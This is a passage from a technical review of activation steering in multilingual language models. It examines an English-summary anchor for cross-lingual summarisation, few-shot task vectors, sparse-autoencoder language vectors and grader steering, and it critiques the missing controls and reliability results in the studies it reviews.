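### What the anchor can transfer

The definition of the language direction also limits what the English summaries can contribute. Averaged over all articles, let $\bar e$ be the English state and $\bar k$ the Korean one. Their difference points along $v$ (apart from the small effect of leaving one article out). Once $v$ is removed, the two averages are therefore the same, and the step splits into three parts:

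$$h' - h \approx \alpha\big[\,P(\bar e_i - \bar e)\;-\;(h - \bar k)\;-\;(\bar k\cdot v)\,v\,\big]$$

$P$ removes the component along $v$. The first term is what distinguishes the English summary of this article from the average English summary. The second term pulls the hidden state towards the average Korean state, whatever the article is about. The last term is a constant shift along the language direction.

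Suppose the averages in the example are $\bar e = (4, 2)$ and $\bar k = (-2, 2)$. Then half of the vertical movement, 0.1, comes from this article's English summary, and the other half would have occurred with an average anchor. This decomposition follows from the equations but doesn't appear in the paper. A better score after steering therefore isn't by itself evidence that the English summary contributed anything useful.

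The direction $u_i$ captures every consistent difference between the English and the target-language summaries, including the difference in quality. If the hidden states of good summaries share a feature that those of bad ones lack, the method removes that feature from the anchor along with the language. The loss should be greatest in languages such as Georgian, where the gap in quality is largest.

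However, removing one direction may leave traces of English, because it makes the two averages equal but single tokens can still differ between languages in other ways. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) uses a more thorough technique, LEACE, which transforms the hidden states so that no linear classifier can tell the languages apart. Even after thorough removal, what remains may be close to English rather than neutral. *When Less Language is More* (2025) removed a whole subspace of language-specific directions from several models, including Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and the hidden states of the other languages then moved towards the English ones, especially in the middle layers.

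Averaging over the summary's tokens also discards their order. A summary that mentions 2019 in its first sentence and a death toll in its last becomes one vector, which the model gets at every step. The anchor could make "2019" somewhat more probable throughout, but it can't indicate where the year belongs.

### Results in five languages

The table gives G-Eval scores for ordinary end-to-end summaries and for steered ones. The averages are calculated from the four scores.

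| Language | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.53 → 3.62 | 3.23 → 3.35 | 4.01 → 4.16 | 3.55 → 3.67 | 3.58 → 3.70 |
| Korean | 3.22 → 3.34 | 3.05 → 3.25 | 3.12 → 3.96 | 3.22 → 3.41 | 3.15 → 3.49 |
| Greek | 2.70 → 2.86 | 2.67 → 2.69 | 3.39 → 3.63 | 3.00 → 3.03 | 2.94 → 3.05 |
| Bengali | 2.40 → 2.45 | 2.63 → 2.61 | 1.85 → 2.48 | 2.68 → 2.53 | 2.39 → 2.52 |
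| Georgian | 1.15 → 1.06 | 1.34 → 1.19 | 1.26 → 1.16 | 1.18 → 1.12 | 1.23 → 1.13 |

Across the five languages, fluency rose by 0.35 on average, while consistency and relevance each rose by about 0.03. Korean improved most, but 62% of its gain was in fluency. Bengali improved overall only because its fluency rose; its consistency and relevance fell. Only Arabic improved fairly evenly across the measures.

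This result is odd for a method meant to carry over the content of a good English summary. Consistency measures whether the summary agrees with the article, and relevance whether it picks out the important points, so these two scores should have risen most. Ryu and colleagues chose the layer partly because wrong numbers and dates become probable there, but they don't report whether steering reduced such errors. The closest measure is consistency, which rose noticeably only in Arabic and Korean.

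Word overlap with the reference summaries hardly changed either. ROUGE-1 went from 0.274 to 0.286 in Korean and from 0.211 to 0.210 in Arabic. In Georgian it fell from 0.049 to 0.038, though ROUGE is unreliable for that language.

The results don't fully support the abstract's claim that the method improves quality consistently across target languages. Summaries got worse in one of the five languages with reported steering scores, and the paper gives no such scores for the other 19. The two high-resource languages among the five, Arabic and Korean, also had more room to improve than most. Spanish and Portuguese, for example, already scored above 4.3 without steering.

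### Why fluency might improve

The way the model generated its summaries may explain why activations from English text made the Korean more fluent. Ryu and colleagues used greedy decoding with no penalty for repetition. Small models that generate text this way often get stuck repeating a phrase, which a judge would mark down for fluency. For Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen instead recommends random sampling with a strong presence penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already occurred. The company says this penalty can reduce endless repetition.

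If the unsteered Korean and Bengali summaries often ended in loops, any small disturbance before layer 23 might have broken some of the loops. A random vector could then have worked as well as the English anchor. Counting repeated phrases in the steered and unsteered summaries, or repeating the comparison with the recommended settings, would show whether this happened.

The pull towards an average state might also matter. It shrinks the differences between hidden states by a tenth, whatever the English summary contains. Even shrinking $h$ towards zero would have an effect. Each layer rescales its input, so layer 23 would compute the same update as before but add it to a state that is 10% smaller. The last layers would then have about 11% more influence on the output relative to the rest of the stack.

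The late position also limits what steering can do, because only the last one or two layers remain. The lower layers have already processed the article for the current token, so the anchor can't help them retrieve the right fact. It may mainly add a fixed bonus to the scores of certain tokens. Decoding the anchor with the logit lens would show which tokens those are.

### Compared with translating the English summary

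Steering requires an English summary of every article. Anyone who has that summary could also simply ask the model to translate it. The summarise-then-translate pipeline does this, and it scored higher in four of the five languages:

| Language | End-to-end | Steered | Summarise, then translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.58 | 3.70 | 3.79 |
| Korean | 3.15 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Greek | 2.94 | 3.05 | 3.22 |
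| Bengali | 2.39 | 2.52 | 3.03 |
| Georgian | 1.23 | 1.13 | 1.60 |

On average, steering closed about a third of the gap between end-to-end summaries and the pipeline. In Korean, steered and pipeline summaries scored level, but only because the steered ones were more fluent (3.96 compared with 3.47). The pipeline was ahead in coherence, consistency and relevance. We would expect this if the pipeline's translation step benefits from using the actual words of the English summary, since steering uses only the average of their activations.

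Nor does steering save generations. The table counts how often the model must generate a text for each article:

| Method | One target language | 24 target languages |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 1 | 24 |
| Summarise, then translate | 2 | 25 |
| Translate, then summarise | 2 | 48 |
| Steering, as in the experiment | 3 | 49 |
| Steering, with language directions already estimated | 2 | 25 |

For each article, the experiment required an English summary, plus an unsteered summary (to estimate the directions) and a steered summary in each target language. A regular user could estimate the directions once and reuse them. Each new article would then require as many generations as the pipeline does, but with longer prompts, because the steered model needs the whole article each time, while the pipeline translates only a short summary.

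Using a larger model improves the summaries far more than steering does. Qwen3.5-9B scored between 4.1 and 4.5 in all five languages without steering. The experiment is therefore more interesting as a test of what hidden states contain than as a way to get better summaries.

### Controls the experiment lacks

Ryu and colleagues tested steering coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1, in steps of 0.01, and chose 0.1. This was the largest value they tried, so a larger one might work better, or it might start to damage the text. Some languages did better with other values, but the researchers used 0.1 for all of them to avoid tuning each language separately.

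The paper reports no separate set of articles for tuning. If the coefficient was chosen using the 200 test articles, the scores are somewhat too favourable, but the effect is probably small because there were only ten candidate values and one was chosen for all languages. The paper also gives no confidence intervals, which would matter for differences as small as those in Greek. The language model used as a judge may also be less reliable in Georgian.

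The paper reports steering only at layer 23, where it helped somewhat in some languages, so the experiment doesn't show that layer 23 is a better place to intervene than other layers. An equal gain at layer 12 would undermine the link between the layer analysis and the steering.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) is more careful on both points. It steers the output language of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in translation and cross-lingual summarisation. For translation, it builds its vectors from one part of the FLORES collection and tests them on another, with about 1,000 sentences per language. It also has a rule for choosing the layer before any steering takes place. At each layer, it computes how strongly the vectors of the different languages correlate with one another and takes the share of this correlation that a single common pattern explains:

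$$f_l = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}, \qquad s_l = 1 - f_l$$

The $\lambda$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. A high $f_l$ means the languages share most of their structure at layer $l$, and a high $s_l$ means they are easy to tell apart. The rule is to steer where the two are equal, which is where $f_l$ is one half. The paper compares this prediction with the results of steering at different layers. Its vectors control only the language, so the rule may not suit an anchor meant to carry content.

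Ryu and colleagues do not report a test that swaps the English anchors between articles, which would be the most informative missing control. The model would summarise one article in Korean while its hidden states moved towards the anchor from another article's English summary. If the scores rose just as much, the content of the English summary contributed nothing. Ryu and colleagues also do not report a test with random vectors of the same length, which would show whether the anchor needs to come from a summary at all.

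### Why Georgian got worse

Ryu and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of high-resource languages lie closer to those of English, so English activations transfer to them more easily. For low-resource languages, some distance from English may remain even after removing the language direction.

The two papers they cite support this only in part. *GradSim* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2023) studied which languages a model should train on together. It compared how training on each language would change the weights of an older type of model, which classifies text but doesn't generate it. It didn't measure how far hidden states are from English. Among the African languages it covered, Swahili and Amharic trained well together although they belong to different families, apparently because the texts were on similar topics.

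*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on the same maths problems in 11 languages. The models' internal route to the answer resembled the one they took in English, more so for high-resource languages. The resemblance was also stronger for problems that the model solved correctly. A large internal difference from English may therefore be a sign that the model is weak in a language, rather than the reason steering fails.

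The steering scores don't follow resource level closely. Bengali, a mid-resource language, gained as much as Arabic, and Georgian is the only low-resource language in the table. Qwen3.5-2B could barely write a usable summary in Georgian before steering. Lasnier and colleagues' results for Wolof suggested that steering elicits an ability that a model already has, which would explain the Georgian result without reference to distance.

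To test the explanation directly, one would first have to measure the distance. One could test whether the anchor for an article lies closer to the Georgian summary of that article than to Georgian summaries of other articles. This is better than comparing average hidden states, which are equal by construction once the language direction is removed. Decoding the states into words could be misleading, since Bayazit and colleagues point out that a hidden state can lie close to one language's cluster without decoding into that language. By repeating the anchor comparison for all 24 languages, one could check whether closeness predicts the gain from steering among languages with similar unsteered scores.

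Changing the distance from English would be a stronger test. In a study of multiple-choice questions, *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) adds a vector that moves hidden states towards English, or reverses its sign to move them towards the original language, and predicts opposite effects on the answers. An experiment on summaries could apply the same shift before the anchor. If distance is the obstacle, the anchor should help more after a shift towards English and less after a shift away from it.

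Burmese and Georgian are both low-resource languages, but Tiny-Aya-Global scores 3.64 in Burmese and 1.62 in Georgian when it summarises end-to-end. If steering improved its Burmese summaries but not its Georgian ones, the amount of training text for a language would matter less than how well the model already writes it.

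## Vectors taken from one task and used in another

The English-summary anchor is built from one article and used only for that article. Other researchers build a vector once and add it to the hidden states for any number of new inputs. In *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering*, Tang, Lv and colleagues (2025) capture the effect of seeing worked examples from a task with plenty of labelled data and transfer it to a task with little. *Multilingual Steering by Design* uses a vector built from a set of translated sentences to steer the output language in both translation and summarisation.

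Both methods subtract one average from another, which cancels whatever the two sets of hidden states have in common. As a rough model, suppose a hidden state is the sum of a content part $c$, a language part $\ell$ and a part $x$ for the effect of any examples in the prompt:

$$h \approx c + \ell + x$$

If the two sets contain the same questions in the same language, and only one set has examples, the difference is $x$. If they contain the same sentences in two languages, the difference is one value of $\ell$ minus the other. Real hidden states aren't exact sums, but treating them as sums helps show what each vector can carry.

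### Carrying over the effect of examples

A zero-shot prompt contains only a task description and a question. A few-shot prompt also contains some solved examples. Tang and colleagues take 20 questions from the source task and run each one both ways, with similar questions from the same task as the examples. They then average the difference in the final token's hidden state at layer $L$:

$$C_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(A_L(f_i) - A_L(z_i)\big)$$

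Here $f_i$ is the few-shot prompt for question $i$, $z_i$ is the zero-shot prompt, and $A_L$ is the hidden state. For a question from the target task, the model gets a zero-shot prompt, and the vector goes into the final token's hidden state:

$$\hat h_L = h_L + \lambda\, C_L$$

The steering coefficient, which the paper calls $\lambda$, is 1. Smaller values had less effect and larger ones damaged the answers.

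The 20 questions should represent the source task without repeating one another. To choose them, Tang and colleagues link similar questions in a graph and simulate influence spreading at random along the links. They repeatedly pick the question that reaches the most others, with a penalty for being close to questions already picked. They choose the layer by accuracy on validation data, and middle layers worked best.

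The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and seven source tasks, such as classifying news topics or judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven source tasks. The middle column shows accuracy for the best of three ways to choose source-task examples for the prompt.

| Target task | Zero-shot | Source examples in the prompt | Steered |
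|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.4 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| Financial Phrasebank (sentiment of news) | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 59.7 |
| SciQ (science) | 91.2 | 91.6 | 94.7 |
| Social-i-QA (social situations) | 69.4 | 69.7 | 72.5 |

On average, steering scored about 3.9 points higher than zero-shot prompting and 3.1 points higher than putting the other task's examples in the prompt. Each test set had only 500 questions, so a single accuracy near 80% has a standard error of almost 2 points. But steering beat zero-shot prompting in all 35 combinations of source and target, which is unlikely to be due to chance even though the combinations share test questions.

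Examples from another task can mislead a model. In one of the paper's cases, the model was asked for the mass of a mixture of 25 grams of salt and 1,000 grams of water. It answered 1,000 grams with no examples, and 975 when given true-or-false questions about passages of text as examples. With steering, it gave the correct answer of 1,025.

Accuracy also depended on where the vector was inserted. With a vector from an easier set of science questions, accuracy on MedMCQA was 62.0% when the vector was inserted at the final token and 57.2% when it was inserted at every token. At a random position, accuracy was 53.2%, slightly below the zero-shot score.

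### What the few-shot vector might contain

Tang and colleagues argue that examples shift the hidden states in nearly the same direction whatever the task. They base this on two-dimensional t-SNE maps in which the shifts look almost parallel. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE tries to keep neighbouring points together and doesn't preserve directions. Cosine similarities between the original vectors would test the claim properly. The accuracies are better evidence, since the choice of source task made little difference to them. On SciQ, for instance, accuracy with steering was between 94.2% and 95.0% for all seven source tasks.

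A vector that works from almost any source can't contain much about a particular task. It may mostly make the model more likely to give its answer in the expected form. An experiment with Amazon reviews in six languages supports this. Without examples, the model classified 89.6% of French reviews correctly but only 76.0% of English ones, and it is unlikely to understand French better than English. Steering raised English accuracy to 89.0% on average. Putting Chinese examples in the prompt lowered English accuracy to 42% or less, while steering with a vector made from Chinese examples raised it to 87%.

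The comparison with untuned models is less clear. Instruction tuning also teaches a model to answer in the requested form, so a vector that does the same should help an untuned model more. The untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B did gain more than the tuned version on all five tasks (20 points compared with 4 on Financial Phrasebank), but the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B gained about equally.

Steering also helped with tasks that need longer answers. A vector from mathematics problems raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 16.7 to 20.6, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 35.3 to 40.5. Mathematics examples in the prompt lowered both scores. Format may matter here too, because a program in the wrong format fails its tests. Building the vector from examples with shuffled answers would test this. If that vector helped just as much, the benefit wouldn't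 depend on the examples being right.

Steering may have had a small advantage in these comparisons. If the validation data came from the target task, the layer was chosen using labelled answers that zero-shot prompting didn't have. None of the tasks was translation or summarisation.

### One language vector for translation and summarisation

*Multilingual Steering by Design* builds its language vectors with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to convert a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and to rebuild the hidden state from that list. Each number ideally stands for one recognisable feature. The researchers trained one set of these networks for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on Wikipedia text in 21 languages, and a second set on English alone.

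Let $z$ be the list for a hidden state $h$. The vector for a language is the average list over text in that language minus the average over text in all the others:

$$w = \bar z^{+} - \bar z^{-}$$

To steer, the method adds $\alpha w$ to the current list and rebuilds the hidden state. It then adds back the part of $h$ that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce:

$$\tilde h = \text{Dec}(z + \alpha w) + \big(h - \text{Dec}(z)\big)$$

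The decoder, Dec, multiplies the list by a matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds a constant. The constant and the term in $z$ cancel, which leaves

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\, W_{\text{dec}}\, w$$

So the method still adds the same vector to every hidden state. $W_{\text{dec}}\,w$ is the average rebuilt state in the target language minus the average rebuilt state in the others. If the autoencoder rebuilt every state perfectly, this would be the ordinary difference of means, so the autoencoder can help only by leaving something out. This follows from the equations, but the paper's tables do not include the natural control, which is steering with the ordinary difference.

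All the vectors come from FLORES sentences. In the translation test, the source sentence is in English and the instruction is in one language, such as German, while the vector steers the output towards another, such as Arabic. The prompt contains no request for Arabic, so the vector has to override the language of the instruction. The summarisation test changes only the prompt, using the same vectors on 108 English documents with reference summaries in Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish.

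The table gives results with the multilingual autoencoders. "Right language" is the percentage of outputs in the language of the vector. COMET is a neural metric of translation quality, and LaSE compares the meaning of a summary with that of the reference.

| Model and layer | Translation: right language | Translation: COMET | Summaries: right language | Summaries: LaSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 6 | 54.2 | 39.8 | 78.7 | 15.8 |
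| Llama, 13 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 24.9 |
| Llama, 15 | 57.0 | 73.3 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| Llama, 19 | 24.1 | 68.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 |
| Llama, 25 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma, 6 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma, 14 | 54.4 | 73.6 | 48.3 | 16.6 |
| Gemma, 23 | 24.3 | 58.2 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Gemma, 32 | 17.1 | 47.4 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma, 40 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At layer 13 of Llama and layer 14 of Gemma, the same vectors switched the language in roughly half to two thirds of cases on both tasks. This is direct evidence that a language vector can carry over from translated sentences to summaries, as the results for language heads had suggested. The best layer carried over less well between tasks. At layer 15, Llama translated into the right language 57% of the time but summarised in it only 30%.

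The experiment shows much less about the quality of the summaries. ROUGE-L never rose above 5 out of 100. Without steering, Llama wrote its summary in the language of the instruction in only 17% of cases, so these untuned models could barely do the task even before steering. In one of the paper's examples, steering made the model write its summary in Arabic, but the vector contained nothing about the election date. The summary correctly reports that Theresa May called an early election but puts the vote in May, while the reference gives 8 June.

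The results for Llama don't support the paper's conclusion that multilingual autoencoders are consistently better than English-only ones. At layer 15, the English-only version produced more summaries in the right language (44% compared with 30%) and a higher ROUGE-L (4.6 compared with 2.1), although its LaSE was lower. On translation, the two versions differed by only a few points at this layer. Differences should be small if both autoencoders rebuild the hidden states well, since both vectors would then be close to the ordinary difference of means.

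### The rule for choosing a layer

The rule described earlier picks the layer where $f_l$, the share of the correlation between language vectors that a single pattern explains, is one half. It requires no trained autoencoder and no test of the output. It picked a region around layers 13 to 15 for Llama, and layers 14 and 23 for Gemma.

The way the vectors are built casts doubt on the paper's reading of a high $f_l$ as a sign that the languages share structure. Each vector is one language's average minus the average of the others, so with only two languages the second vector is the first with its sign reversed. A single axis then explains all the variation, and $f_l$ is 1 at every layer, however different the languages are. If 21 languages were all equally far apart, $f_l$ would be 1/20. A high $f_l$ therefore means that the languages differ mainly along one axis, which could separate, for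 example, Latin from non-Latin scripts. The rule could still predict good layers, but not necessarily for the reason the paper gives.

The rule's predictions were partly right. The predicted layers gave the best COMET and LaSE scores of the five layers in the table for each model, except that Gemma's layer 23 was far behind layer 14. Llama's summaries, however, had the best language accuracy at layer 6. The paper therefore defends the rule as a way to balance language accuracy and quality.

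The comparison between layers is also confounded, because hidden states and language vectors vary in size with depth but the steering coefficient was the same at every layer (5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma). A COMET score of 4 at Gemma's layer 6 suggests broken text, so the coefficient may have been too large there, and a smaller one might have given a much better score.

### Steering every layer at once

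*ReCoVeR the Target Language* avoids choosing a layer by steering all of them. Its vector $r$ for a language is that language's average hidden state on FLORES minus the mean of the averages for all languages. When a prompt in one language asks for an answer in another, the method pushes towards the target and away from the source:

$$\hat h = h + \alpha\,\frac{r_{\text{target}} - r_{\text{source}}}{\|r_{\text{target}} - r_{\text{source}}\|}$$

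Here the prompt already asks for the target language, and steering only helps the model follow that instruction. The summarisation results for Llama 3.1 8B show the effect of steering with an untrained version of the method. Language accuracy is the percentage of lines in the requested language.

| Source and target language | Language accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 100 → 100 | 0.29 → 0.29 |
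| Spanish to French | 0 → 100 | 0.17 → 0.23 |
| French to Turkish | 96.4 → 98.8 | 0.20 → 0.19 |
| Turkish to Swahili | 3.0 → 85.2 | 0.04 → 0.08 |

The vector raised ROUGE scores only where the model had been writing in the wrong language and left them almost unchanged elsewhere, so it didn't make the model better at summarising. It didn't impair the model's knowledge either, as accuracy on MMLU questions in five languages changed by at most 0.4 points.

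The researchers also tested Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, on general questions in six languages, leaving one layer unsteered at a time. With every layer steered, 90.5% of lines were in the requested language. Accuracy fell most when they left out layer 1 or 2. It also fell noticeably when they left out one of layers 22 to 27, but leaving out a middle layer had less effect.

This result may be compatible with the seemingly opposite ones for Llama and Gemma, where the middle layers were among the best places to steer, because the experiments measured different things. Steering a single layer shows how much that layer can do alone, while leaving one out shows whether the other layers can make up for it. A middle layer could be a good place for a single intervention and still be dispensable when its neighbours get similar vectors. The models also differed, and the test in Qwen2.5 didn't include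 summaries.

### Steering the models that grade summaries

A language vector can also change how a model judges text. In *SteerEval*, Casola, Shim and colleagues (2026) steered models that grade summaries in German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and checked whether the grades moved closer to human ones. They reasoned that models might grade badly in these languages because the hidden states for them are poorly aligned with those for English. Their vector is the average hidden state on 500 English sentences minus the average on the translations. They added it to one layer, multiplied by a positive coefficient to steer towards English or a negative one to steer away from it.

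GPTScore, one grading method, grades a summary by the average log probability a model assigns to it after a prompt for, say, a concise summary. The table gives the correlation with human ratings, averaged over six qualities, for COMET and for GPTScore with Aya Expanse 8B. COMET also compares each summary with a human reference, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Aya's.

| Grader and vector | German | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
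|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, unsteered | 0.017 | 0.150 | 0.240 | 0.190 | 0.181 |
| Aya, vector for each language | 0.018 | 0.155 | 0.247 | 0.198 | 0.185 |
| Aya, one averaged vector | 0.021 | 0.156 | 0.248 | 0.199 | 0.188 |
| COMET, unsteered | 0.248 | 0.266 | 0.358 | 0.380 | 0.290 |
| COMET, vector for each language | 0.279 | 0.318 | 0.351 | 0.360 | 0.295 |
| COMET, one averaged vector | 0.275 | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.392 | 0.297 |

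The gains for Aya were consistent but tiny, at most 0.009, and those for COMET were larger. A single vector averaged over the five languages did about as well as separate ones, and for COMET it avoided the losses in Russian and Turkish. The separate vectors are similar partly because they are all built to end at English. Even if all the languages were equally far apart, any two of these vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

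For GPTScore, the best coefficient was usually negative and the best layer was usually the last, so the grades improved when the hidden states moved away from English. This is evidence against the idea that better alignment with English would help. A simpler explanation is that GPTScore depends on the probability of German or Turkish words, and pushing the last layer away from English makes those words more likely. Casola and colleagues describe the averaged vector as needing no tuning, but they chose its sign and layer after seeing what had worked for the separate vectors.

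Aya did better when asked directly for a grade, but its average correlation with human ratings was still only 0.21 to 0.25. A small rise in the grades a model gives summaries after steering is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer them.

### What each kind of vector can carry

| Vector | What the subtraction removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot minus zero-shot | The question, the task description and the language | The effect of having seen examples |
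| One language minus others | Content that appears in every language | The output language |
| English-summary anchor | An estimate of the English direction | Some content of one document, plus general features of summaries |

Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. Language vectors work in summarisation, but in Llama they barely change the score of a summary that is already correct. The few-shot vector worked across many tasks, but it is an average over 20 unrelated questions, so it can't contain a fact from a new article. The anchor could contain such a fact, but the improvement in fluency that Ryu and colleagues found doesn't show that the model used it.

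One could compare the few-shot vector, the language vector and the anchor on the same Korean summaries. The few-shot vector would come from English summarisation prompts with and without example summaries. If it carries only the effect of the examples, it should bring the Korean summaries closer to them in length and style without reducing the number of wrong dates. The language vector should make a difference only when the model fails to write in Korean. The anchor should reduce errors about its own article.

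## How reliable steering is, and whether the located layer is the one to steer

Most of the steering results so far come from a few models, usually chosen by the researchers who proposed the method. Two larger evaluations give a better idea of how reliable such results are. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) steered the summaries written by 13 models.

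### Three methods on many models

DoLa, the first of the three methods, changes the model's output probabilities rather than its hidden states. It compares the final prediction with a logit-lens prediction from an earlier layer and favours the tokens whose probability has grown most:

$$F(x) = \log\frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}$$

Here $q_L$ is the final layer's distribution and $q_P$ is whichever earlier layer's distribution differs most from it. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.30 between these layers, while that of a popular misconception rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The misconception is still more probable at the final layer, but DoLa picks the right answer because its probability grew thirtyfold, while the misconception's only doubled.

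Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models. On FACTOR, where the model must choose the factual continuation of a news text, accuracy rose from 58% to 63% in Llama 7B, which is from the model family used in the original DoLa work. It fell from 51% to 48% in Pythia 6.9B and changed by at most one point in the other eight models. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Llama 7B's score rose from 26% to 32% and Pythia's from 23% to 26%, but Qwen 2 72B's fell from 44% to 39%.

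Part of the originally reported benefit came from a scoring error. The inventors summed $F$ over the tokens of each answer without converting it into probabilities, which favoured longer answers. Da Silva and colleagues reproduced this bias in Llama 2 7B by adding a constant to every token's score, without comparing any layers. This raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 28.5% to 33.5%, while DoLa with correct scoring reached 28.9%.

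The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", a model can infer that it should produce an antonym. Both methods store the effect of such examples and insert it when the prompt contains only "big →".

A function vector is a sum over attention heads. The experimenter averages each head's output over prompts with ten examples, then keeps the $n$ heads whose averages best restore the right answer when patched into prompts with uninformative examples:

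$$v_{\text{function}} = \sum_{j \in A_n} \bar a_j, \qquad h'_l = h_l + \alpha\, v_{\text{function}}$$

$A_n$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar a_j$ is the average output of head $j$. The heads can come from any layer, but their sum goes into a single layer, $l$. A task vector requires no choice of heads. It is the whole hidden state that a prompt with five examples produces at layer $l$, and it replaces the current hidden state instead of adding to it:

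$$h'_l = v_{\text{task}}$$

Da Silva and colleagues tested both on 11 word-pair tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and four other European languages. They tried every layer and, for function vectors, eight head counts and eight steering coefficients. The table shows how often the best setting, with no examples in the prompt, exceeded a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples.

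| Method | Over 50% | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even with the full search, about a quarter of the model-task combinations didn't reach half the accuracy the model gets with five examples. This figure is optimistic, as Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge. A 32-layer model has up to 2,048 settings for function vectors, and with only 50 test pairs per task, some settings will do well by luck. The figure also doesn't distinguish vectors that had no effect from vectors that lowered accuracy.

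Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Instruction tuning improved function vectors on average but made task vectors worse.

### The assumptions behind the methods

Under the logit lens, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stay low and then begin to rise sharply at the same layer. This conflicts with DoLa's assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually over the layers, and it makes it hard to tell from an earlier layer which answer is right. The lens showed a similar sudden rise in the MEA analysis of cross-lingual summaries.

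Function vectors rely on the assumption that a few attention heads carry a task. In GPT-J, two of the 448 heads were nearly enough for naming capitals. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no effect on the same task until it included 128 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512 heads, half of the model's total.

Both kinds of vector also work only if the model responds to them in at least one layer. Some models did not respond in any layer, and for the others the best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Da Silva and colleagues compared model features such as vocabulary size and the number of layers and heads, but found nothing that explained the failures.

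Function vectors had particular trouble translating from English, and did better with 64 or 128 heads than with fewer. Translating into English required far fewer heads. The language heads that Lasnier and colleagues found may explain the difference. If the uninformative examples used to select heads only put correct words in the wrong pairs, the answers in an English-to-French task are still in French, so the method would overlook heads that signal the target language. This would matter less for English, the model's default. Some of the failures may therefore come from how the method selects heads, rather than from translation being spread over more than a hundred of them.

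The study is strong evidence that a steering method can work in one model and fail in another, even after a thorough search for good settings. It is weaker evidence about steering longer texts, because DoLa adds no vector and the study tried the other two methods only on word pairs.

### Steering what a summary is like

Braun and colleagues studied longer texts. For sentiment, toxicity and readability, they built difference-of-means vectors, each from 100 pairs of texts that a language model had written to differ mainly in that property. For topics, they contrasted the description of one topic with the descriptions of 49 others. They added the vectors to middle or late layers of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat conversations in one sentence, news articles in three and scientific papers in ten.

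The steering coefficient ranged from −5 to 5. A coefficient of 1 moves the model's hidden state by the average difference between the two kinds of text. The table compares steering with prompting for news summaries by the smallest Llama model, which has a billion parameters. The prompts included a request for the property or its opposite, such as simple or complex language.

| Property | Steered, −2 | Steered, −1 | Prompted against | Neutral | Prompted for | Steered, 1 | Steered, 2 |
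|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (0 to 1) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Simplicity (US school grade, lower is simpler) | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Braun and colleagues say that steering with a coefficient of 1 matches or exceeds prompting for topic and sentiment, but for positive sentiment it scored slightly lower (0.20 compared with 0.27), and steering clearly overtook prompting only at a coefficient of 2. Toxicity also appeared only at coefficients of about 2 or more, probably because safety training suppresses it. The topic scores depend partly on how many topic-related words appear, so a summary can score well by repeating them, without choosing better content.

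Strong steering came at a high cost. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded a sample of summaries from 0 to 1, apparently ones steered for readability:

| Coefficient | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
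| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

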